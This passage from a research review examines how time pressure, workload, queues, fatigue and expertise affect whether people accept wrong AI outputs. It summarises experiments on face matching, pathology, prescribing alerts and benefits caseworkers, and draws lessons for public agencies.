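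| No AI | n/a | n/a | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |

Among people who saw the AI output first, over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% under time pressure. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that time pressure makes people accept more wrong AI outputs. The rise from 36% to 44% among those who answered first was only marginal. The two groups differed significantly only under time pressure, when those who saw the AI output first over-relied more.

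Yet accuracy with the AI fell by only about three points under time pressure, while accuracy among people working alone fell by fifteen. Accepted errors rose even more per hour than per case, because people worked faster under pressure. At these speeds, a person who saw the AI output first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without the timer and accept roughly three poor recommendations. With the timer, the same person would finish about 29 and accept roughly seven.

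The AI may not have caused all of the 18-point rise. Hurried people make more mistakes of their own, and some would have picked the second-best medicine without any advice. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the choice of a plainly wrong medicine, since there were five to choose from, but the over-reliance figure counts both choices together.

*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) also found that behaviour learned under time pressure persisted after the pressure ended. In two sessions, 72 students used an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who began under time pressure learned to comply with the aid, and they kept complying in the second session even when they had time to overrule it. This served them well because the aid was so accurate, but the same habit with a poor tool would mean that the damage done by a backlog continues after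 the backlog has cleared.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the cost-benefit account, under which people should return to checking as soon as time pressure eases. A defender of the account could reply that the students had learned that following the aid was worthwhile and were still choosing sensibly. These experiments covered only a session or two, so they don't show whether habits formed over six months in an office would fade faster or slower.

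### Faces and tumour cells

Comparing a face with a passport photograph is a government task that takes seconds. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave their final one. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

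| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Decisions changed | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the published averages.)

Participants changed their decisions more often, and the system helped them more, when they saw the faces for 2 seconds rather than 10. The researchers describe this in their title as greater reliance, but they also note that hurried participants had more wrong first answers to change. That accounts for nearly all of the rise. The number of changed decisions was equal to about 46% of the number of wrong first answers at 10 seconds and about 48% at 2 seconds. Participants gave way to the system about as readily in both conditions, but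 disagreed with it more often when they had less time to see the faces.

The last column of the table concerns automation bias. When the system was wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers at every viewing time, because people abandoned correct answers. The researchers had predicted that pressure would make people accept more system errors. Their statistical test did not support this, although the fall in accuracy looks considerably worse under pressure, at 44% against 31%.

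The percentages are relative, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of first answers on these trials were correct at 10 seconds and 40% at 2 seconds. A 31% fall from the first figure is about 16 points, and a 44% fall from the second is about 18. The test compared falls in points, so it would have found almost no difference in this example. Both measures are legitimate. The fall in points gives the number of extra people the system misled, and the relative fall gives the share of correct judgments lost after its advice.

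Each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, one on a pair of matching faces and one on a pair of different faces. A person's accuracy on these trials could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Hua and colleagues say this may be why they found no effect, and that a longer test is needed. In an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, they found the pattern they had predicted but no significant effects. Results in the same direction from two experiments are at most weak evidence that time pressure makes people accept more errors.

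The data on confidence are more troubling than the data on time, because how sure participants felt had a large effect on whether they switched to the system's answer, while whether that answer was right had almost no effect. Participants who had been guessing switched in 30% of trials when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt certain switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. The faces had disappeared before the system's answer came up, so participants had little besides their confidence to go on. Because they couldn't check the answer against the faces, the experiment can't show whether people in a hurry skip that check.

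In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the experts could check the AI's estimate against the image, which stayed visible beside it. The 28 experts judged 20 images in each round, and half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

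Experts using the AI reversed a correct judgment in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These reversals are too few to rule out an effect of time pressure. If the judgments are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about four percentage points lower under pressure to four points higher, so a rise from 7% to 11% would be consistent with the data. Across both conditions, the AI led experts to reverse more correct judgments (38) than incorrect ones (29), although it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average.

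Time pressure seemed to make the reversals worse when they happened. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The severity finding comes from two groups of 19 judgments that varied widely, and the researchers describe the difference without testing its significance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval from about 4 points less error under time pressure to 21 points more, so there may be no difference.

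The finding on reliance is firmer. The experts' average weight of advice, measured with a variant of the usual formula, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure, a statistically significant increase. The same experts also worked without AI, so we can check whether relying on it hurt them overall. The countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 points with the AI. The AI helped slightly more under pressure, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

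### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in how tight the time limit was compared with people's usual pace, and in how accurate the AI was compared with people working unaided. The table summarizes three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Limit under pressure | Usual time | AI accuracy | Unaided accuracy | Acceptance of wrong outputs under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 85% | 88% | Not measured separately |
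| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60 seconds (recommended) | 76 seconds | 70% | 66% | Rose from 41% to 59% when the AI output came first |
| Hua and colleagues | 2 seconds | 5 to 6 seconds | 92% | 68% | No clear rise |

In the luggage experiment, the tighter limit was about as long as people took on average anyway. Participants coped partly by working faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second instead of 11.3%. Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice and his co-workers used much stronger pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The strength of the pressure can't be the whole explanation, however, because Hua and colleagues set the tightest limit of the three relative to people's usual pace and found no clear rise in accepted errors. Their limit applied to looking at the faces, and participants had unlimited time to consider the system's answer.

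The accuracy of the AI relative to the person also matters. The luggage screeners were slightly more accurate than their aid, so they had nothing to gain by deferring to it. The people comparing faces were much less accurate than theirs. They scored 79%, but would have scored 92.3% by agreeing with the system every time, even though they would then have accepted all of its errors. This makes the experiment poorly suited to measuring the harm of agreeing too much. As their tools improve, many agencies may also reach the point where staff would be more accurate if they always agreed with the AI.

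Then there is the shortage of errors. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong outputs when they have enough time and 50% under pressure, which any agency would want to know about. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong outputs that participants must see in each condition is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384.

Hua and colleagues had 258, from 129 people who saw two each. Testing the same people in every condition makes an experiment somewhat more sensitive than this formula implies, but they could still have missed an effect of ten points. Changes in rare events are harder to detect. Detecting a rise in reversals from 7% to 10% of all judgments would take about 1,350 judgments in each condition, and Rosbach and colleagues had 280.

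Accurate AI tools give researchers few errors with which to study over-reliance. A tool that is right 92.3% of the time has to produce about 260 outputs to yield 20 errors. Researchers can't easily fix this by making the AI wrong more often, because people who notice frequent errors will stop trusting it. Swaroop and colleagues had plenty of errors to study because 40% of their AI's recommendations were second-best or wrong, but a record like that should deter most buyers. Omission errors are even rarer. The luggage aid overlooked a weapon in only two of the 120 images that each person judged with its help, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether time pressure makes people miss weapons that the aid has missed.

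### From images to case files

In short perceptual tasks, researchers know the right answer to every item, can assign people to time limits at random, and can collect hundreds of decisions in an hour. This makes the tasks useful for studying how people combine weak evidence of their own with a machine's answer, and how the order of the two matters. The tasks may also be fairly realistic for passport control. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, and a border officer has to do much more in that time than look at the photograph.

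Eight more seconds with a pair of faces gives a participant a better look at the same evidence, while ten more minutes with an asylum file might let a caseworker find new evidence, such as a medical report that the AI summary left out and that could reverse the decision. The caseworker has to choose to open the report, and none of the face or tumour experiments includes a choice of that kind. The luggage experiment comes closest, because its participants chose how much of the bag to uncover.

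A countdown also gives every item the same time, whereas a caseworker with 20 files and a day to finish them can take five minutes from an easy file and spend them on a hard one. Rosbach and colleagues note that in their own field, too, pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a timer on each. Being able to move time between cases could protect the difficult ones, but it could also leave them with less time if a confident AI output makes them look easy.

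The experiment that most resembles reading a case file included no AI errors. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. Participants had seven documents of uneven relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision; people in a pilot study with no time limit took about 20 minutes. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all. The chatbot had all seven documents and ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

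With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about whether a source could be trusted. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to do better. An AI tool may therefore help a hurried caseworker but hold back one with more time.

A memory test after the task gives more direct evidence about checking. Participants who began without the chatbot remembered much more of the documents when they had 30 minutes rather than 10, but the extra time brought no such improvement for those who had the chatbot from the start. If caseworkers behave the same way, giving them more time after they see a summary may not lead them to read more of the file, and they can't notice that the summary contradicts a document they never took in. But Zhi and colleagues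 found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants had little opportunity to accept or catch an error.

Planting errors in a task like this would be expensive but possible. If the AI made two errors in every 26 files and each file took 20 minutes, a caseworker would need nearly nine hours to see two errors. By the calculation above, 192 caseworkers in each condition would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong outputs accepted. Few university laboratories could recruit that many, but a large benefits agency could run the test on old files whose correct outcomes it knows.

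## Experiments on mental load, competing tasks and queues

Work can be demanding even without a time limit. A benefits officer with enough time for a file may still have to read it between phone calls, find it three times as thick as the last one, and watch the queue grow on screen. Experiments on conditions like these have had mixed results. Having other tasks to do clearly makes people miss the failures of an automated system. Longer and more complex work makes people check each item less, but in the fullest experiment on the subject, they didn't accept more errors as a result. People who had been awake for more than 20 hours were more careful with an automated aid than when they were rested.

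### Other tasks to do

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people work on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

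After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When participants had only the systems to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Participants therefore neglected the routine only when they had other work and the routine behaved predictably, as expected under the attention account. Some of the constant routines were poor, so people may have relaxed because the routine was consistent and not because it was good.

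A visa officer who has to answer the phone while using a tool that performs consistently would meet both conditions, and would pass the twenty-minute mark early in the working day. But participants checked the tool by looking at a display, which almost anyone can keep doing when they have no other task. The officer has to read documents and compare them, which may be hard enough to discourage people from checking even when nothing else needs their attention.

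### When the check is hard work

Many researchers took results like these to mean that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) examined this view by reviewing 40 studies selected from 890 papers. They included only tasks that participants could have done by hand, with automated outputs that participants could have checked, which excluded errors that nobody had a chance to catch. They then rated how complex it was to check the automation in each task.

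Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks that were complex to check, typically tasks that involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring for one. They concluded that automation bias seems to depend on how much cognitive load people experience in a decision, and that competing tasks are only one source of that load. If so, one difficult check could strain a person about as much as several easy checks at once.

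Most casework is closer to diagnosis than to monitoring, so if the review is right, an asylum caseworker is at risk of automation bias even when working without distractions. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The review compares different tasks from different studies, and diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways besides the work of checking the automation's output. Few of the studies reported whether people with the automation made significantly more errors than people without it, so some of the apparent bias in complex tasks may be mistakes that people would have made anyway.

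To find out whether complexity matters, researchers have to vary it within one task. Bailey and Scerbo did this with a monitoring task, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. In the easier version, participants watched gauges with the danger zones marked. In the harder version, they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four types of reading. They monitored the system less well in the harder version. The difference is similar for a benefits officer whose screen shows a claimant's income with or without the legal limit beside it.

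### Eight prescriptions instead of three

The electronic prescribing experiment is more relevant to casework because it tested complexity in a task with documents to consult. The researchers had 120 students in the last two years of an Australian medical degree each prescribe for nine patients on a simulated hospital system. For each patient, the students saw a brief history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. They were supposed to leave it out, and a drug reference in the system contained everything they needed to identify it.

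Short lists had three medicines and long ones had eight, with more symptoms, allergies and test results to compare them against. For three of the nine patients, the system gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and wrongly flagged a safe one. With those last three patients, a student could make both an omission error, by prescribing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error, by withholding the safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check them in the drug reference. The students had no time limit.

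| | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed it: correct alerts | Missed it: wrong alerts | Withheld a safe medicine: no alerts | Withheld it: wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three prescriptions | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three, with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight prescriptions | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

The alerts had a very large effect in both directions. With three prescriptions, a correct alert prevented about 38 missed dangers per hundred patients and a wrong one added about 33. If those rates held in practice, students would miss fewer dangers with the alerts than without them unless the alerts were wrong for more than about half of patients. (Some students also had trouble recognising good advice. They overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine anyway, sometimes with the explanation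 that it was the patient's usual dose.)

Longer lists did not make the students more likely to accept wrong alerts. The table shows that, compared with working without alerts on lists of the same length, wrong alerts raised the share of missed dangers by 33 percentage points on short lists and 27 points on long ones. A rough calculation that treats the results as independent puts the true difference between 23 points less harm on long lists and 10 points more, so a modest worsening is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

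False alarms also added less harm on long lists than on shorter ones (52 points compared with 66), mostly because students with long lists withheld more safe medicines even without alerts. The hypothetical caseworkers in the first section show the same pattern, in which pressure causes mistakes that the AI would otherwise have caused.

The long lists may not have been hard enough to test the idea. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines on lists of either length, and the researchers suspect the two levels of complexity were too similar. They also suggest that even the short lists may have been complex enough to produce automation bias. Since 79% of students already missed the danger on a short list, there was little room for a long one to make things worse.

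The interruptions were an even weaker test. While a student was looking at drug information, the system presented a separate dose calculation, and the student had to find and remember three facts before continuing. The half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen, so students could easily resume them. Because the interruption came during a check, the experiment could show only whether it spoiled checks already started, not whether a day full of interruptions would stop people from starting them.

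### What the students looked at

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used the system's logs to measure how much the students checked, leaving out the interrupted cases. Students opened at least one drug reference in 65% of the remaining cases. In those cases, they spent 34% of their time on references when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were right. Part of this reduction is sensible, since students can see from a correct alert which medicine to look up. But wrong alerts made students less likely to open the one reference that would have revealed the danger.

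The length of the list made a difference of similar size. Students spent 34% of their time on references with short lists and 20% with long ones. But they also took about twice as long over the long lists (a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds), so the total time they spent on references was similar. Multiplying the median times by the shares gives roughly 55 seconds for a short list and 63 seconds for a long one, though this is only approximate because the medians include cases in which nobody opened a reference. The students seem to have allowed about a minute of checking per patient, however many medicines there were, which is around 18 seconds per medicine on a short list and 8 on a long one.

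This is the worry with heavy caseloads, yet the students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine about as often on long lists as on short ones. Perhaps they checked only the medicines that looked risky. If caseworkers can do the same, their checking time per item could fall a long way before they accept more errors. But a final-year medical student has some idea which drugs are dangerous for a patient with kidney disease, whereas an official reading a fluent AI summary of an asylum interview may not know which sentences to doubt.

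Students who checked references more made fewer errors. Those who didn't open the relevant reference were more likely to withhold a safe medicine after a false alarm and to miss a danger the system had not flagged. Among students who opened references, those who were misled by a false alarm had spent 24% of their time on them, compared with 30% for those who made no such error. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that the reduced checking caused the errors. However, they did not assign students to check more or less, so students who took the exercise less seriously (the reward was two cinema vouchers) may have both checked less and thought less about what they read.

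Many students opened the right reference and still made the wrong decision. Without alerts, 35% missed the danger despite opening the reference that described it. With wrong alerts, 46% did so, and 46% withheld a safe medicine despite opening a reference that contradicted the alarm. Lyell and colleagues connect this to "looking but not seeing", in which people bring information up on the screen but don't process it well enough to notice the conflict. Other researchers had observed this in simulated control rooms.

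These results partly support both sides of the dispute about why people check less, since some students skipped the reference and others opened it but missed what it contained. Staff who behave like the second group would be a harder problem for an agency, because an audit log would show that they had opened the evidence, and a rule requiring everyone to open it would not change their decisions.

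Of the 120 students, 34 opened at least one reference for every patient in the analysis and 11 never opened any. But among the cases with a reference open, differences between students explained only 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent on it. The same student checked a lot in one case and little in another, so an agency probably can't solve the problem by hiring conscientious people.

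### Low reported load and missed errors

In a third paper on this experiment, from 2018, the researchers tested whether high cognitive load caused the errors. Lyell and colleagues summarise the results in their later paper. Students found the long lists significantly more demanding than the short ones, but those who made omission errors experienced lower load than those who didn't. Load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who didn't.

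The students who missed dangers did not feel more overloaded than the others, which counts against overload as the cause. The researchers suggest instead that these students had put less mental effort into the task. A person's sense of load depends on both what the task demands and how hard the person works at it, so someone who skims a file will feel less load than someone who reads it.

This can badly mislead a manager. In an invented example, two caseworkers check AI summaries of short and long files, and each rates the mental load from 1 to 9.

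| | Reported load | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful caseworker, short files | 5 | 10% |
| Careful caseworker, long files | 8 | 30% |
| Hasty caseworker, short files | 2 | 50% |
| Hasty caseworker, long files | 4 | 70% |

Longer files make both caseworkers feel more strain and miss more errors. On average, though, the careful caseworker reports a load of 6.5 and misses 20% of errors, while the hasty one reports 3 and misses 60%. A manager who compared the two would conclude that feeling overloaded protects people from mistakes. The prescribing experiment supports the example's comparison between people, but not its assumption that longer files increase missed errors, because longer lists raised the load without raising missed dangers.

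Over-reliance on AI may therefore increase with the load a job imposes but not with the load staff report. To test this, researchers need to set the load themselves or count the pages and cases, then record which materials staff open. If reported load falls after an agency introduces an AI tool, the tool may be doing useful work, or staff may have stopped checking its output.

Conversational AI can make work feel easier even when its user is making mistakes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which Ong and colleagues had clinicians work on difficult eye cases with and without such a tool. With the AI, clinicians were more confident and rated their mental burden lower, even when they had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. The study only compared work with and without the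 AI, so it doesn't show what happens when clinicians are busier. But it suggests that overworked caseworkers couldn't tell from how easy a case felt whether they had got it wrong.

### A queue of customers

Students in the prescribing experiment could spend an extra minute on one patient without keeping anyone waiting, but a caseworker with a backlog cannot. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, reproduced this constraint in a laboratory with simulated customers who arrived at random and waited in line. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* puts the number of participants at roughly 400.

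Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes and recommended one of eight others. Some participants had an algorithm, either a superior or an inferior one, that made a recommendation from the same ratings. They had to click a button to see its choice, which also selected that joke, so they could submit it with one more click. Participants' pay depended on how much customers liked the jokes and how long customers waited, including time in line.

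The busy version had five rounds of five minutes, with a customer arriving every 8 seconds on average. Snyder and colleagues' instructions to participants show the queue as a column of yellow circles beside the current customer. Someone who takes 10 seconds per customer will serve about 30 in a round while 37 or 38 arrive, and customers served near the end will have been in the system for about a minute. If seven people are waiting, spending five more seconds on one joke adds 40 seconds of delay in total, including the current customer's.

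Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the queue was busy and when the algorithm was good. With the superior algorithm, they made better recommendations than people without an algorithm. In the busy version, they also became especially quick in later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's choice. This is the closest laboratory evidence of how a caseload might change the use of AI, and in this case the change helped because participants learned to rely on a good tool.

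Participants with the inferior algorithm made slightly worse recommendations than people with no algorithm, so some must have followed advice they would have done better to ignore, which is mild over-reliance. The comparison is between a poor algorithm and none, so it is not evidence that the queue caused the over-reliance.

Busy participants may also have used the advice more because they had more experience with it. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), found that people generally relied on the algorithm very little, that they relied on it more under high load, and that this effect grew over time. The researchers attributed the growth to experience, since busier participants serve more customers and so have more chances to see how well the algorithm performs. If so, the busy participants had better grounds for trusting it,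 and a fair comparison would look at people who had served the same number of customers.

The participants saw what they had earned from each customer immediately after serving them, but caseworkers rarely learn from their decisions this way. A benefits officer who accepts a wrong output may find out eight months later, when the claimant wins an appeal, or may never find out. A heavier caseload gives the officer more experience of using the tool without much more evidence about whether it is right. Jokes are also a poor stand-in for cases because participants had no file in which to look up the right answer, so the experiment can measure how willing people are to defer in a queue but not how many checks they skip.

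People with the algorithm worked faster than those without one only when the algorithm was good and the queue was busy, even though everyone would have gained by working faster. In the other conditions, people who consulted the algorithm still spent time deciding whether to follow it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a range of behaviour from weighing the advice to accepting it by default. The gains in speed came partly from people moving towards default acceptance. An agency that buys AI to clear a backlog, and promises both faster decisions and careful human review, may find that the staff who speed up are those who have stopped reviewing.

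Keppler told the University of Michigan that trust in generative AI is hard to build because the technology keeps changing and is often inconsistent. In the 1993 flight simulation, people with other work to do were better at catching a routine's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. Inconsistency might therefore help keep caseworkers alert, if they can see it. If an update makes a tool worse at one kind of claim but its outputs look as polished as before, nothing will prompt caseworkers to start checking again.

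### Tired operators

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) tested whether exhausted people check a decision aid less. Participants used the aid to identify and manage faults in a simulated control room. Each worked one session during the day and another at night after more than 20 hours awake.

The tired participants were more careful with the aid and less prone to automation bias and complacency. Reichenbach and colleagues think people who knew they were impaired compensated by giving more attention to possible failures of the aid. That left less attention for a second task they were doing at the same time, and they did worse on it. They were also at greater risk of doing badly when they had to return to working without the aid.

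One night in a laboratory is very different from a year of understaffing. Participants knew the night was unusual and would end, and people can make an effort for a few hours that they couldn't keep up for months. A caseworker who has been tired for that long may no longer notice being impaired. Even so, the result rules out the simplest version of the claim, that any strain automatically reduces checking.

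The control room experiment and the 1993 flight simulation both placed a second demand on people's attention, but they produced opposite results. In the flight simulation, people neglected the automated task while they handled tracking and fuel by hand. In the control room, managing faults with the aid was the main job, and people did worse on the side task. Which task people neglect under strain may therefore depend on which they regard as the main one. A caseworker whose manager counts finished files has good reason to regard checking the AI output as the side task.

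## How officials and caseworkers respond to wrong AI advice

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students, volunteers or medical staff. Caseworkers know the rules they apply, have seen many similar cases and may have to defend a bad decision, so they might catch errors that a volunteer would accept. If they rarely follow wrong AI advice to begin with, a heavy workload has less over-reliance to worsen.

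The evidence is mixed. Caseworkers who answered questions about benefit rules often followed a chatbot's wrong answers, while child welfare staff who used risk scores mostly relied on their own judgment. The child welfare staff also had much more information to check the AI output against.

### Wrong answers about food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Its rules are so complicated that applicants often ask caseworkers at nonprofits for help. These caseworkers don't approve or refuse claims, and they cover so many programmes that it is hard to become expert in any one.

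Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 of these caseworkers in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions. To make the questions hard, the researchers took the topics from government data on errors in SNAP cases. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability. The researchers assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions came from OpenAI models, but the researchers controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 out of 45.

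Caseworkers scored 49% alone and 70% with chatbot suggestions. Their scores rose with the chatbots' accuracy, from 57% with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% correct) to 73% with the middle group (80% to 93%) and 76% with the best (96% to 100%).

The researchers measured the effect of wrong suggestions using the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong answer from the models.

| Questions | Correct answers after a wrong suggestion | Correct answers with no suggestion | Correct answers after a right suggestion |
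|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38% | 72.9% |

This is strong evidence of over-reliance among practising caseworkers. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 60%, which the researchers round to two thirds. There were only four easy questions, but caseworkers lost nearly the same share of their correct answers (59%) on the eleven medium ones. On hard questions, accuracy had little room to fall, because caseworkers without suggestions did no better than guessing.

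A chatbot can therefore raise average accuracy and still do harm where staff are already competent. At the rates in the table, it would have to be right about 81% of the time on easy questions to avoid lowering accuracy, compared with 17% on hard questions.

### Following good and bad advice alike

The caseworkers could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Across the 35 questions, correct suggestions eliminated 56% of the wrong answers people gave when working alone, and incorrect suggestions eliminated 51% of the right answers. The correlation between how accurate caseworkers thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

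The results are close to what a simple rule predicts. Under this rule, also used in the earlier arithmetic on time pressure, caseworkers follow the chatbot without checking in a fixed share of cases and decide the rest alone. With a share of 55%, the predicted scores are 57%, 70% and 76% at the midpoints of the three ranges of chatbot accuracy. The actual scores were 57%, 73% and 76%. The match doesn't prove that caseworkers followed such a rule, but it shows that they could have reached these scores with very little ability to spot errors.

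Gosciak and colleagues consider caseworkers' failure to follow correct suggestions a much larger problem than their acceptance of wrong ones, and the figures support this view. Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96% by agreeing every time, yet they scored 76%. The researchers call this levelling-off an "AI underreliance plateau". If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions like the 35 in the table, its 15 wrong suggestions would add about 3 errors, while caseworkers would get about 23 questions wrong despite a correct suggestion.

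But if caseworkers can't tell which suggestions are right, encouraging them to trust the chatbot will also increase over-reliance. Suppose the chatbot is 85% accurate. Under the simple rule, if caseworkers adopted 80% of its answers instead of 55%, their accuracy would rise from 69% to 78%, but they would also adopt about 12 wrong suggestions per 100 questions instead of about 8. An agency might accept that trade-off for general enquiries but not for questions that determine whether a family gets food.

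An accuracy of 85% is realistic. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles scored 85% on the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% on open-ended versions. Newer models may do better, so the researchers set the accuracy themselves instead of testing one product.

Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate over-reliance. The researchers selected the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question and asked participants not to use Google, other chatbots or any other outside help, so caseworkers could check a suggestion only against what they remembered. At work, some would have opened the policy manual, but the experiment can't show how many.

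### Time, effort and attention

The suggestions saved almost no time. The median time per question averaged 37 seconds with them and 38 seconds without. Caseworkers may have spent less time thinking but more time reading the suggestions, which appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing. They could skip this effect but did so on only 13% of questions.

The suggestions also did not clearly reduce effort. Among caseworkers with suggestions, 56% reported high or very high mental effort, compared with 61% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No one in the experiment had a longer queue, so neither measure shows what would happen with one.

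The experiment came closest to busy conditions by accident, because some participants were not paying close attention. Partway through, one question instructed participants to choose an answer they would otherwise be unlikely to pick, and 37% failed to do so. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main analysis because they thought including them better reflected the competing demands on caseworkers' attention at work. That is reasonable, but people can also stop reading carefully because an online test is long and dull. Those who failed were somewhat less accurate on average, though not significantly so. Even a significant difference in overall accuracy wouldn't show that they had accepted more wrong suggestions.

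### Dutch officials and the teacher's score

Three Dutch experiments seem to show the opposite, and other researchers sometimes cite them as evidence that officials are not prone to automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score out of 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

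The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that human consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95% accurate. The table shows how many people followed the scores by dismissing the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
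| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments were small and not statistically significant. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they tested as a greater tendency to follow an algorithm than a human expert.

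This test measures only whether officials accept wrong advice more often from a computer than from a person, so it can miss over-reliance on AI. A benefits officer who accepts every wrong recommendation, whether it comes from a computer or a senior colleague, would show no automation bias on this test, but claimants would still get wrong decisions. For the question of workload, the share of wrong AI outputs that officials accept matters more than whether they would have accepted the same advice from a person.

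The overall rates are more informative because they show that few people followed the score. In the first experiment, 11.5% of people in the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and almost as many (11.2%) dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. The score seems to have had very little influence, so the experiments offered little chance to detect over-reliance.

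It is also unclear whether participants were wrong to ignore the score, because the teachers were fictional and nobody could know which would have performed worst. Participants who believed the claim of 95% accuracy arguably should have given the score more weight. The experiments therefore show that people prefer a colleague's written account to an unexplained number, but they do not show that people can recognise a wrong number.

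Checking was also unusually easy because the evidence that contradicted the score was a sentence or two long and was beside it in the same table. A caseworker might have to find the equivalent sentence on page 40 of a file. When Vasconcelos and colleagues made errors obvious at a glance in their maze experiments, participants also stopped accepting them.

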